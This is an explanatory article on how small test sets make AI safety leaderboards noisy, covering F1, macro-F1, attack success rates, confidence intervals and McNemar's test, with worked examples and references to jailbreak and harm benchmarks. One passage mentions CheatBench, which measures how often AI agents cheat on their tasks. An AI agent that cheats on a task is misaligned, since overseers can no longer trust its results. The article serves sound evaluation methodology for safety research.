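# Statistical noise in leaderboards with small test sets for AI safety benchmarks and competitions

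## What a score on a hundred examples measures

A safety leaderboard ranks AI models, or the tools that monitor them, by their scores on a shared set of test cases. Some leaderboards belong to standing benchmarks, which anyone can run at any time, and others to competitions with a closing date and prizes. Both kinds rank entries by counting right and wrong answers, often on only a hundred or so cases, so adjacent entries may differ by a single case.

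Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System* (2026), a fairly typical contest held in spring 2026, invited individuals to build models that detect harmful conversations between AI agents, where ordinary-sounding talk hides the harmful intent. Entrants trained on one file of labelled conversations, marked each conversation in a second file TRUE (harmful) or FALSE, and uploaded their answers to the competition platform bitgrit for scoring. First place paid $1,500, second $1,000 and third $500, with ties going to the earlier submission. The public brief gives neither the number of test conversations nor the metric, so a reader cannot tell whether the first- and second-place entries, $500 apart in prize money, differed by twenty conversations or by one.

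An *entry* is a model, detector or system that a leaderboard scores and ranks. The *test set* is the labelled examples that the organisers use for scoring. Competitions often show a provisional public leaderboard while they run and decide the result on a final one computed on withheld data.

### From right and wrong answers to a score

Suppose the entries are detectors that read a transcript and label it harmful or harmless. A harmful transcript is a true positive (TP) if the detector flags it and a false negative (FN) if it doesn't. A harmless transcript is a false positive (FP) if the detector flags it and a true negative (TN) if it doesn't. The counts of these four outcomes make up the *confusion matrix*, and most of the scores on a detector leaderboard are calculated from them.

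*Precision* is the share of flagged transcripts that really are harmful, TP/(TP+FP). *Recall* is the share of harmful transcripts that the detector flags, TP/(TP+FN). The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The F1 formula doesn't include true negatives, so a useless detector can score like a mediocre but working one. On a test set where half the transcripts are harmful, a detector that flags every transcript has perfect recall and a precision of one half, which gives it an F1 of 0.667.

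Two other metrics avoid this problem. *Macro-F1* averages the F1 score for finding harmful transcripts and the F1 score for finding harmless ones. The flag-everything detector gets 0.333. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of harmful transcripts labelled correctly and the share of harmless ones labelled correctly. The detector gets 0.5 on this metric, no better than random guessing.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) ranks language models as content moderators by their macro-F1 in deciding whether to flag each item. Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% of the harmful items but flagged 85% of the harmless ones, and it finished last with a macro-F1 of 0.443. Hu balanced the two classes because a model that flags everything looks perfect on a set with only harmful items.

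Many detectors give each transcript a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a measure of such a detector's performance that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half.

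Leaderboards for jailbreaks (prompts built to get a model past its own safeguards) mostly use the *attack success rate*, the percentage of attempts that get the target model to produce the forbidden behaviour. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the average of c(f(x), y) over all N test cases x, where f(x) is the target model's output, y is the harmful behaviour, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the output exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has a public leaderboard that uses this rate to track attacks, which aim to raise it, and defences, which aim to lower it. The rate is a proportion, like accuracy, so most of what holds for a detector's accuracy on 100 transcripts also holds for an attack's success rate on 100 behaviours.

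### Two detectors, one transcript apart

Now take two invented detectors, A and B. Both labelled the same 100 transcripts, 50 of them harmful and 50 harmless.

| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 43 | 7 | 7 | 43 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| Detector B | 43 | 8 | 7 | 42 | 0.843 | 0.860 | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.850 |

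A's F1 is 86/100 = 0.860. B raises one more false alarm, which adds 1 to the denominator, so B's F1 is 86/101 = 0.851. On a leaderboard with three decimals, A leads by 0.009 because of a single transcript, but a reader used to test sets with tens of thousands of examples may well take that for a modest but real lead.

Suppose instead that A had missed one more harmful transcript. TP falls to 42 and FN rises to 8, so A's F1 becomes 84/99 = 0.848, and B leads. A miss lowers F1 slightly more than a false alarm does because it takes 2 off the numerator and only 1 off the denominator. Either error changes F1 by about 0.01, so one example can reverse the order of two systems separated by that much.

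(The table gives totals only. It does not show whether A and B went wrong on the same transcripts, and a proper comparison of the two will need to know.)

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) put 100 plainly unsafe requests to 15 language models and counted the unsafe responses, so one percentage point is one request. Without a safety instruction in the prompt, Claude 2.1 and Llama2 had unsafe response rates of 0%, GPT-4 and Falcon 1%, StableLM 23% and Vicuna 24%. The 15 models had 13 different scores, and six of the 12 gaps between adjacent scores were a single request. Each type of harm has only 20 requests, so GPT-4's one unsafe response appears as a 5% rate for scams and fraud.

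The same thing happens on somewhat larger sets. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) compares several rules for choosing among candidate answers on a benchmark with 221 questions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, two of the older rules score 65.6% and 65.2%, a difference of one correct answer (145 against 144).

A ranking on a small test set can still be reliable. Hu drew smaller subsamples from the Safety-Flag items and found that the macro-F1 ranking was stable at about 100 items per source benchmark, with a rank correlation of at least 0.99 (1 would mean an identical order). But Safety-Flag pools seven source benchmarks, which makes about 700 items in all, and the five ranked models are far apart, with gaps between neighbours ranging from 0.031 to 0.196. A hundred examples can easily separate a good detector from one that flags nearly everything, but the ranking becomes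 less reliable when scores are close, as one would expect them to be at the top of a competition.

### The transcripts outside the test set

People read nearly every leaderboard as evidence about cases that are not on it. The bitgrit brief, for example, describes its test file as a check on how a model performs "on unseen data". A benchmark can also be treated as a fixed exam, and on these 100 transcripts A did beat B by one, whatever the statistics. That would settle the matter if only these transcripts were at stake, but their labels are already known, so nobody needs a detector for them.

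The *population* is all the transcripts that could have ended up in the test set, and an entry's *true score* is the score it would get on all of them. The measured score differs from the true score because the organisers happened to pick these 100 transcripts. With a different 100, the same entry A might have scored 0.82 or 0.90. A confidence interval gives a range for the true score that allows for this chance variation.

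The population depends on how the organisers built the set, and it is often narrower than the benchmark's name suggests. If they drew transcripts at random from a company's logs, the population is those logs. If they wrote the examples by hand, as Vidgen and colleagues did, there was no random draw, and the nearest thing to a population is the set of prompts that the same people might have written to the same instructions. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that real users may type something else. A statistical margin covers the chance error in sampling from the population, but not the difference between that population and real-world use, which remains however large the sample is.

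Class balance is the clearest case. A's 0.860 applies to a population in which half of all transcripts are harmful. If only 1 transcript in 100 were harmful and A's error rates stayed the same, then in 10,000 transcripts A would catch 86 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 1,386 (14%) of the 9,900 harmless ones. Precision would drop to about 0.06 and F1 to about 0.11, only because the population changed.

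A test set can also contain fewer independent examples than its size suggests. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. Its 440 tasks are 110 base tasks in four versions each, with a detailed or open-ended wording and with or without a hint about which function to call first. An agent that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so for most purposes the sample size is closer to 110 than to 440. Askell et al. (2021) reported some earlier evidence of this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. When they wrote the HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) benchmark, they began with several paraphrases of many questions, found that the variations rarely confused large models, and dropped them.

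### How large the sets are

The table below lists six safety benchmarks with the sizes given in their own papers. One of them, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), measures whether models refuse safe requests that merely sound dangerous. The fourth column is 100 divided by the number of examples, which is how many percentage points the score falls if one example changes from right to wrong.

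| Benchmark | One example is | Number of examples | One example is worth | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | a plainly unsafe request | 100 | 1.0 | Vidgen and colleagues |
| JailbreakBench | a harmful behaviour to elicit | 100, plus 100 harmless counterparts | 1.0 | Chao and colleagues |
| HHH | a choice between answers | about 200; 221 in the version now in use | 0.45 | Askell and colleagues |
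| AgentHarm | a harmful task for an agent | 440, of which 264 in the public test set | up to 0.38 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| XSTest | a prompt to answer or to refuse | 250 safe, 200 unsafe | 0.4 (safe), 0.5 (unsafe) | Röttger and colleagues |
| HarmBench | a harmful behaviour to elicit | 510, of which 410 in the test set | 0.24 | Mazeika and colleagues |

HarmBench is large compared with earlier evaluations of jailbreak attacks. Mazeika and colleagues surveyed those evaluations and found that most had fewer than 100 distinct behaviours.

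Researchers still rank new models on these sets, though some are old. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 26 small language models through five suites, including SimpleSafetyTests and the 400 text behaviours of HarmBench. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, scored 77 models on the same two. A set of 100 pass-or-fail items allows only 101 different scores, so 77 models are bound to score close together, especially at the safe end. Even on the larger HarmBench, 19 of the 77 models gave safe responses 95% to 100% of the time.

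### Why they stay small

Labelling is the most obvious expense. For SimpleSafetyTests, three trained annotators each labelled all 3,000 responses, work that Vidgen and colleagues call labour-intensive and expensive. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 jailbreak attempts to choose an automatic judge. Writing the examples also takes human work. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried generating tasks with language models but found the results unrealistic and of low quality, so they wrote every task by hand and had a second person review it.

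Harmful transcripts are also rare. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, someone sampling at random must read about 50,000 to collect the 50 harmful ones that A and B were tested on. Organisers therefore write or stage the harmful cases, which brings back the work of writing examples and makes the set a sample of what its designers could think of.

Hazardous content limits how widely organisers can share their data. Vidgen and colleagues release the models' responses only on request because of their content. In the contest for detecting harmful agent conversations, entrants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before downloading the data, and the bitgrit rules required them to delete it afterwards. These restrictions make it hard to grow a test set through outside contributions.

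The last reason test sets are small is that some benchmarks test agents, though the cost of running agents is easy to overstate. One pass of GPT-4o through AgentHarm's public test set cost about $1 to $4 in September 2024, so computing costs did not limit that benchmark to 110 base tasks. Its tasks are short and its tools are simulated. Andriushchenko and colleagues kept the tasks simple partly so that they could include more of them and detect smaller differences between models. By their count, agent benchmarks with harder tasks in a single domain have only 10 to 30. Newer benchmarks can have just as few tasks in a single setting. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures how often AI agents cheat on their tasks, includes a drawing competition in which one setting has twenty briefs. Three of the agents worked through all twenty, and the other main agents have results for at most the first ten.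 With ten episodes, each episode accounts for ten percentage points of an agent's cheating rate.

Some safety benchmarks are large. Among the six that Spagliardi and colleagues analysed, SafetyBench has 11,435 questions and AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts. The first is multiple choice, so scoring needs only an answer key, and the second relies on automatic judgments of the responses. Safety benchmarks of this size usually either use a simpler format or go without human checks of each answer. They also require more computing, since running whole suites of this kind takes on the order of 100,000 responses. Spagliardi and colleagues add that most of those responses help little in ranking the models, because only the items on which models disagree can separate them.

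## Putting a confidence interval on one score

Detector A scored 0.860 on both accuracy and F1. The 95% in a 95% confidence interval for its true score describes the method, not any single interval. If the organisers repeatedly drew new test sets and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true score. The percentage that actually do is the method's *coverage*, and for several popular methods it falls below 95% on small test sets. A good method has the right coverage with intervals as narrow as possible, since an interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true score but is uninformative.

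The methods below assume the examples are independent draws from the population. Related examples, such as the four versions of each AgentHarm task, make the real uncertainty larger than these formulas give.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is a proportion, the number of right answers divided by n, the number of examples. The *central limit theorem* states that an average of many independent results varies from sample to sample in roughly a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. For a measured proportion p the standard error is

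SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and the 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × SE, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. For A, the standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14/100) = 0.035, and the interval runs from 0.79 to 0.93. Statisticians call this the normal or *Wald* interval.

The formula computes the standard error as if the measured score were the true one, a weakness that matters on safety benchmarks. When luck has pushed the measured score very high, the standard error is too small and the interval is too narrow.

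The *Wilson interval* avoids this by working backwards. It contains every possible true accuracy q for which the measured score would be unsurprising, meaning that p lies within 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n) of q. Solving that condition for q gives, with z = 1.96,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For A, the interval is 0.78 to 0.91. Its centre has moved slightly towards 0.5, from 0.860 to 0.847, and the interval can never go below 0 or above 1.

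The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the same backwards reasoning but replaces the normal curve with exact binomial probabilities (the chance of each possible number of right answers out of n). Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true accuracy, but it is somewhat wider. For A it runs from 0.78 to 0.92.

### A standard error for F1

A confidence interval for F1 is harder to compute because F1 is not an average over examples. Its numerator and its denominator, 2TP + FP + FN, both vary from one test set to the next. The usual approach is the *delta method*, which approximates F1 as a linear function of the counts over the small range in which they are likely to vary.

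Let a = TP/n be the share of transcripts that are true positives, and b = (FP + FN)/n the share on which the detector errs. Then

F1 = 2a/(2a + b).

The slope of F1 is 2b/(2a + b)² as a changes and −2a/(2a + b)² as b changes. Over repeated test sets, a has variance a(1 − a)/n and b has variance b(1 − b)/n. Their covariance is −ab/n, which is negative because a transcript that counts towards one share cannot count towards the other. The delta method multiplies each variance by the square of its slope, and adds twice the product of the two slopes and the covariance:

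variance of F1 ≈ 4ab[b(1 − a) + a(1 − b) + 2ab] / (n(2a + b)⁴).

The terms in ab inside the square brackets cancel, which leaves

variance of F1 ≈ 4ab(a + b) / (n(2a + b)⁴).

For A, a = 0.43, b = 0.14 and 2a + b = 1, so the variance is 4 × 0.43 × 0.14 × 0.57/100 = 0.00137. The standard error is its square root, 0.037, and the 95% interval is 0.86 ± 0.073, or 0.79 to 0.93. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the same variance in a form that is easier to compute from a published confusion matrix: F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)/(2TP + FP + FN).

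The derivation treats the number of harmful transcripts in the test set as random. If the organisers fixed it at 50, A's standard error drops slightly, to 0.035, because the count no longer adds variation. The difference is too small to matter here, and the larger figure is safer to report.

The interval is about 0.145 wide, roughly sixteen times the 0.009 gap between A and B. That alone doesn't determine whether A is better, because both detectors labelled the same transcripts and so share much of their sampling error. But it does mean that the third decimal of A's score carries no information about its true score, and the second carries very little.

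### Turning F1 into a proportion

There is a neater route that avoids the straight-line approximation. Leave out the true negatives, which F1 ignores anyway, and take the share of true positives among the transcripts that remain:

J = TP/(TP + FP + FN).

This is the *Jaccard coefficient*. Dividing the top and bottom of the F1 formula by TP + FP + FN gives

F1 = 2J/(1 + J).

F1 always rises when J rises, so putting both ends of an interval for J through this formula gives an interval for F1. J is an ordinary proportion, so the Wilson interval applies to it directly. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, proposed this conversion and called it the Wilson indirect method.

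For A, J is 43/57 = 0.754. The Wilson formula with n = 57 gives 0.629 to 0.848 for J, and the conversion gives 0.77 to 0.92 for F1. This interval correctly extends further below 0.86 than above it, since 0.86 is closer to 1 than to 0. The same conversion works with the Clopper–Pearson interval.

The n of 57 is important because the width of an F1 score's interval depends on the number of transcripts that are harmful or flagged. Adding easy harmless transcripts to a test set barely narrows it. Lam and colleagues trained a language model, BERT, to find suggestions among posts on a software forum, and tested it on 833 posts, of which only 87 were suggestions. BERT had 77 true positives, 44 false positives and 10 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.740 with an interval from 0.669 to 0.801. That interval is 0.13 wide, hardly narrower than A's, although the test set is more than eight times as large.

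### The bootstrap

Some metrics have no convenient formula at all. The *bootstrap* handles almost any of them by using the test set as a stand-in for the population and drawing new test sets from it. The *percentile bootstrap* for A's F1 goes like this:

1. List the 100 transcripts with A's outcome on each (TP, FP, FN or TN).
2. Draw 100 transcripts from the list at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some transcripts will appear two or three times and others not at all.
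3. Compute F1 on the new set. A draw with 46 true positives, 5 false positives, 8 false negatives and 41 true negatives gives 92/105 = 0.876.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 9,999 scores, and sort them.
5. Take the 250th and the 9,750th scores as the ends of the interval. They cut off 2.5% of the scores on each side.

For A this gives an interval of about 0.78 to 0.93, and the endpoints shift very slightly from run to run because the draws are random. The computation takes seconds on a laptop and doesn't require running the detector again, since it resamples only the recorded outcomes.

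The percentile method assumes that resampled scores scatter around the measured score the same way measured scores scatter around the true one. This is not quite right for a high F1, because the scatter is lopsided and widens as the true score falls. The *BCa bootstrap* (bias-corrected and accelerated) uses two more numbers to choose different cut-off points in the same 9,999 scores.

The first, z₀, corrects for bias. It is the share of resampled scores at or below the measured score, converted to a position on the standard normal curve. A share of one half gives z₀ = 0. For A the share is slightly under one half, so z₀ is about −0.02.

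The other number is the acceleration, which allows for the changing width. To calculate it, we leave out one transcript at a time and recompute F1 on the remaining 99. A scores 84/98 = 0.857 without one of its true positives, 86/99 = 0.869 without one of its errors, and still 0.860 without a true negative. We then subtract each of the 100 results from their mean to get differences d. The acceleration is Σd³ / [6(Σd²)^(3/2)], which is about −0.026 for A. It is negative because removing one of the few errors moves the score three times as far as removing a true positive.

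The lower cut-off is then the share of the standard normal curve that lies below

z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − acceleration × (z₀ − 1.96)),

and the upper one uses +1.96 in place of −1.96. For A the cut-offs move from 2.5% and 97.5% to about 1.8% and 96.6%. The interval becomes 0.77 to 0.92, the same as the Wilson interval to two decimals.

A third version, the *basic* or reverse percentile bootstrap, flips the percentile interval around the measured score. It is a poor default. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) found that it had the worst coverage of the three in the great majority of the cases tested.

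### A Bayesian interval

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which true scores are plausible before anyone sees the results, and updates it with the data. A range that contains 95% of the updated distribution is a 95% *credible interval*. People who accept the prior can say that the true score has a 95% probability of lying in that range, which is usually what they want to say.

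The usual neutral starting assumption is that every true accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After 86 right answers and 14 wrong ones, this updates to a beta distribution with parameters 87 and 15 (each count plus one). Its middle 95% runs from 0.78 to 0.91, nearly the same as the Wilson interval.

For F1, Bowyer and colleagues apply the same idea to all four cells of the confusion matrix. They add one to each count, which gives 44, 8, 8 and 44 for A, and use the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. A few lines of code can draw several thousand sets of shares from it, compute F1 for each set and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. A's credible interval is about 0.76 to 0.91.

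This is the lowest of A's F1 intervals because of the prior. Adding one to each cell is equivalent to seeing one extra true positive and two extra errors, so the prior lowers F1 slightly even though it treats the four cells equally. With 57 relevant transcripts, the drop is about 0.01. It would be much larger on a test set with only five or ten harmful examples, where anyone using this method should check how much a different prior changes the result.

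| Method | A's 95% interval for F1 |
|---|---|
| Normal, with the delta-method standard error | 0.79 to 0.93 |
| Wilson interval for J, converted | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.78 to 0.93 |
| BCa bootstrap | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| Bayesian, one added to each cell | 0.76 to 0.91 |

The methods differ by at most 0.03 at either end, far less than the width of any of the intervals. A competition that published any one of these intervals would give entrants much more information than if it published only the score of 0.860.

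### How often the intervals are right

To measure coverage, researchers need to know the true score, so they use simulated data. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four test sizes, 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, making 80,000 simulated evaluations. They computed intervals by several methods and counted how many contained the true value. They repeated the procedure five times to check that the results were stable.

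With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval also fell short of its stated coverage, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to theirs even on the smaller test sets.

On this evidence, Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators should stop using the central limit theorem when they have fewer than a few hundred examples. This partly contradicts Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which recommends the normal formula for language model evaluations and extends it to groups of related questions. Both papers recommend error bars on every score, and they agree about benchmarks with thousands of questions, but they disagree about test sets of the size that safety competitions use.

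A shortfall of 2.5 points is hardly the "dramatically" underestimated uncertainty that Bowyer and colleagues describe in their abstract, though that word fits their smaller sizes better. But 92.5% is an average over all true accuracies, and the average hides a lot. Binomial probabilities give the exact coverage for any particular true accuracy on 100 examples:

| True accuracy | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
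|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.95 | 88% | 97% |
| 0.99 | 63% | 92% |

For a detector like A, the choice of method makes little difference, and Miller's formula is fine. But for an entry that is right 99% of the time, the normal interval misses the true accuracy more than a third of the time. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a sample size at which the normal interval becomes safe, probably because, as the table shows, that depends at least as much on the score. The Wilson interval takes one line of code in standard software, so there is little reason to check first whether the normal interval would be good enough.

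Their evidence for the Bayesian intervals is weaker than it looks. They drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method uses as its prior, which guarantees that a credible interval has the right average coverage. They also ran fairer simulations that drew the true scores from other distributions. The results were more modest, but the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones and often did better, especially on small sets.

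For F1, the most useful comparison comes from Lam and colleagues, who simulated a million test sets for each of 18 combinations of sample size, class balance, precision and recall. One combination is close to A's situation, with half the examples positive and precision and recall both at 0.8. The 95% intervals had the following coverage.

| Examples | Normal (delta method) | Wilson for J | Clopper–Pearson for J |
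|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90.5% | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| 50 | 92.5% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| 100 | 94.1% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| 500 | 94.8% | 95.0% | 95.7% |

The converted Wilson interval also had the shortest average length at 100 examples, 0.170 compared with 0.172 for the normal interval and 0.183 for Clopper–Pearson. It covers better without being wider, so it is the natural choice for a detector's F1. At 25 examples, 23% of the normal intervals extended beyond the possible range of 0 to 1.

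### Why macro averages need more examples

Macro-F1 is harder to estimate precisely than F1 when one class is small. It weights every class equally, so a class with seven examples has as much influence as one with seventy. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) derived delta-method formulas for the confidence intervals of both macro-F1 and micro-F1 in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*. Micro-F1 pools all the classifications before computing the score, and it equals accuracy when every example has exactly one label.

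Their worked example has 100 cases in three classes of 7, 74 and 19. The micro-averaged F1 is 0.87, with an interval from 0.80 to 0.94. The macro-averaged F1 is 0.69, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.82, almost twice as wide. Most of the extra width comes from the smallest class, because the classifier got only two of its seven cases right and one more or one fewer would change the average noticeably.

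Small test sets also reduce the interval's coverage. Takahashi and colleagues simulated three classes with 80%, 10% and 10% of the examples. The nominal 95% interval for macro-F1 covered the true value 79% of the time with 25 examples, 86% with 50 and 91% with 100, and reached 94% only with 500. When the three classes were equally common, coverage reached 94% with 100 examples.

André and colleagues found the same pattern using real model outputs. They took 19 trained models on each of 24 medical imaging tasks, half of which involved classifying images and half outlining organs or tumours. For each model and task, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's outputs and treated it as the truth. They then drew as many as 10,000 samples at each of several sizes, mostly between 10 and 250, and computed intervals on every sample. This is more realistic than drawing from a textbook distribution,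 but coverage is still measured against a fitted distribution and not a real population.

On the classification tasks, every metric compared, including F1, needed more examples for reliable intervals when macro-averaged than when micro-averaged. Accuracy reached about 94% coverage with roughly 50 examples, whereas balanced accuracy, a macro average, needed about three times as many. The macro intervals weren't consistently wider, so you can't tell from their width that they are less reliable.

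Among the bootstrap methods, the percentile version was the most dependable across settings, and BCa had better coverage for F1 and AUROC when samples were small. Bowyer and colleagues advise against the bootstrap, but their measurements are compatible with these results. Both groups found coverage below 95% on small samples, but André and colleagues counted a method as adequate if it typically reached 92% and rarely fell below 90%, while Bowyer and colleagues required the full 95%. For accuracy, André and colleagues also found the Wilson interval better than any bootstrap at every size they tested, though the difference was large enough to matter only below about 25 examples.

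None of this is a serious problem for A. With 50 transcripts in each class and equal numbers of both kinds of error, the delta method gives its macro-F1 a standard error of 0.035, the same as for accuracy. If the test set had 90 harmless transcripts and 10 harmful ones, the total of 100 would be misleading, because macro-F1 would depend heavily on the 10 harmful ones.

### No failures in a hundred

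Scores at or near 0% or 100% are common in safety work. Claude 2.1 and Llama2 gave no unsafe responses to the 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests, and a strong defence may stop every attack in a jailbreak benchmark. The normal interval is useless for these scores. With p = 0, the standard error is √(0 × 1/100) = 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that 100 tests can prove failure is impossible. With one, two or three failures, the interval has some width but extends below zero.

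The bootstrap fails in the same way. A sample with no failures can only produce resamples with no failures, so every resampled rate is 0. André and colleagues' data include a skin-image task in which 98% of the images belonged to a single class and seven of the models were about 98% accurate. With samples of 50 images, the percentile bootstrap's 95% intervals for accuracy had coverage between 57% and 69%. Most of this shortfall comes from samples in which the model makes no errors. A model that is right 98% of the time gets all 50 images right in 36% of samples, and each of those samples yields a zero-width interval at 100%, which misses the true value.

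Bowyer and colleagues show the problem on a published benchmark, LangChain's 20-question test of tool use, in which models spell out strings by calling a separate tool for each letter. Some models got every question right or every question wrong, so their normal-approximation intervals had zero width. Other models had intervals that extended below 0 or above 1.

The exact calculation is easy. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of no failures in 100 independent tests is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. Find the q at which this probability falls to 5%:

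(1 − q)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295.

If a system has no failures in 100 trials, 3% is a one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because a rate above about 3% would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For other sample sizes, 3/n approximates this bound well unless n is tiny. A two-sided 95% interval allots half of its 5% error to the lower end, so its upper limit is slightly higher, at 3.6% by Clopper–Pearson and 3.7% by Wilson. With no failures the lower limit is 0 anyway, so the one-sided bound is usually the one to report, provided the report labels it as one-sided.

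GPT-4 had one failure in 100 on SimpleSafetyTests, for which the same kind of bound is 4.7%. So leaderboard scores of 0% and 1% mean that the true failure rates are probably below 3% and 5%, respectively. A model would need 299 tests without a failure to bring the bound down to 1%.

Perfect scores need a confidence interval too. If a detector catches all 50 harmful transcripts, its measured recall is 1, but its true miss rate could be as high as 5.8%. If it also raises no false alarms, its F1 is 1 and the delta method gives a standard error of zero, whereas the converted Wilson interval runs from 0.96 to 1.

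The 3% bound does not apply to an attacker who searches for a request that works. A model that fails on 1% of requests will pass a 100-request test without a failure 37% of the time, but an attacker who tries a thousand requests will probably find several that succeed.

### Which method to use

Existing software covers all of these methods. SciPy, a standard Python library, has the Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and bootstrap intervals, with BCa as its default bootstrap. A smaller library, *confidenceinterval*, has Takahashi and colleagues' F1 formula. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* mixes methods, using that formula for F1 and the percentile bootstrap for the other metrics.

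| Score to report | Method | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, recall or attack success rate on about 100 examples | Wilson | The normal interval is just as good for scores in the middle of the range |
| A rate with no failures, or only a few | Clopper–Pearson, one-sided if only the upper limit matters | About 3/n when there are no failures; never the normal interval or the bootstrap |
| F1 of a detector with two classes | Wilson for J, converted with 2J/(1 + J) | Report TP, FP and FN too, since they determine the width |
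| Macro-F1 or balanced accuracy | Percentile or BCa bootstrap | Report the size of the smallest class; treat the interval as too optimistic if that class has only about ten examples |
| AUROC | BCa bootstrap | Resample whole transcripts with their suspicion scores |
| A metric with no formula, or a probability that the true score exceeds some threshold | Bayesian, from the four cells of the confusion matrix | Try a second prior if any cell is nearly empty |
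| Any of these on several thousand examples | Normal approximation | Still unsafe if the failures number only a handful |

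## Testing whether two entries differ

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to test whether two detectors differ. A's 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0.78 to 0.91 and B's from 0.77 to 0.91. Many readers would conclude from the overlap that A and B are indistinguishable, which happens to be right in this case. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models write unit tests, still counts a model as distinguishable from the runner-up if their intervals don't overlap, though it also reports a paired test.

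The overlap rule requires too much evidence even when two entries were tested on different examples. Two 95% intervals of equal width separate only when the gap between the scores reaches 3.92 standard errors (1.96 for each interval). Chance rarely produces a gap that large between equally good entries, because one would have to be lucky and the other unlucky. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is only √2 times that of one score, so a gap of 2.77 standard errors is enough for 95% confidence.

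The rule also doesn't account for both entries having labelled the same transcripts. If the organisers happen to draw an easy set, both scores rise and the gap between them hardly changes. A *paired comparison*, which compares the entries example by example, removes this shared variation. With standard errors like those of A and B, the overlap rule would require a lead of about 0.14 in accuracy, an unpaired test 0.10 and a paired test 0.08. Non-overlapping intervals are therefore good evidence of a difference, but overlap isn't evidence that the entries are equally accurate.

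### Counting the disagreements

A paired comparison needs to know which transcripts each detector got right. For A and B the counts are:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 78 | 8 |
| **A wrong** | 7 | 7 |

Exactly one of the two detectors is correct on each of 15 transcripts, which are called *discordant examples*. The other 85 affect both scores equally, so they can't show which detector is better.

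*McNemar's test*, published by the psychologist Quinn McNemar in 1947, uses only the discordant examples. Its null hypothesis is that A and B have the same true accuracy. If that is true, each disagreement is equally likely to favour A or B. The *p-value* is then the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. Here p = 1, because 8 to 7 is the most even split possible with 15 disagreements.

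This is the exact version of the test, which can be run in SciPy with `binomtest(8, 15, 0.5)`. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B. An older version replaces the coin-toss probabilities with a chi-squared approximation. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and the approximation otherwise.

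With 15 disagreements, A would need to win 12 to 3 for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.035). A split of 11 to 4 gives p = 0.12.

Most leaderboards publish only totals, but these are enough to show that some leads are too small to pass the exact test. A lead of one right answer always gives p = 1, because it is the most even split possible with an odd number of disagreements. The smallest lead that can reach p < 0.05 is six, and only when the entries disagree on exactly six examples and the leader gets all six right (p = 0.031). On a 100-example leaderboard, an accuracy gap of 0.05 or less is therefore never significant at that level.

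These p-values are two-sided, meaning they count lopsided splits in either direction. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version that halves the p-value when the result points the expected way. They test whether compressing a language model has damaged it, so they know beforehand which direction matters. On a leaderboard, nobody knows in advance who will lead, and choosing the direction after seeing the scores would be cheating.

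### The size of the difference

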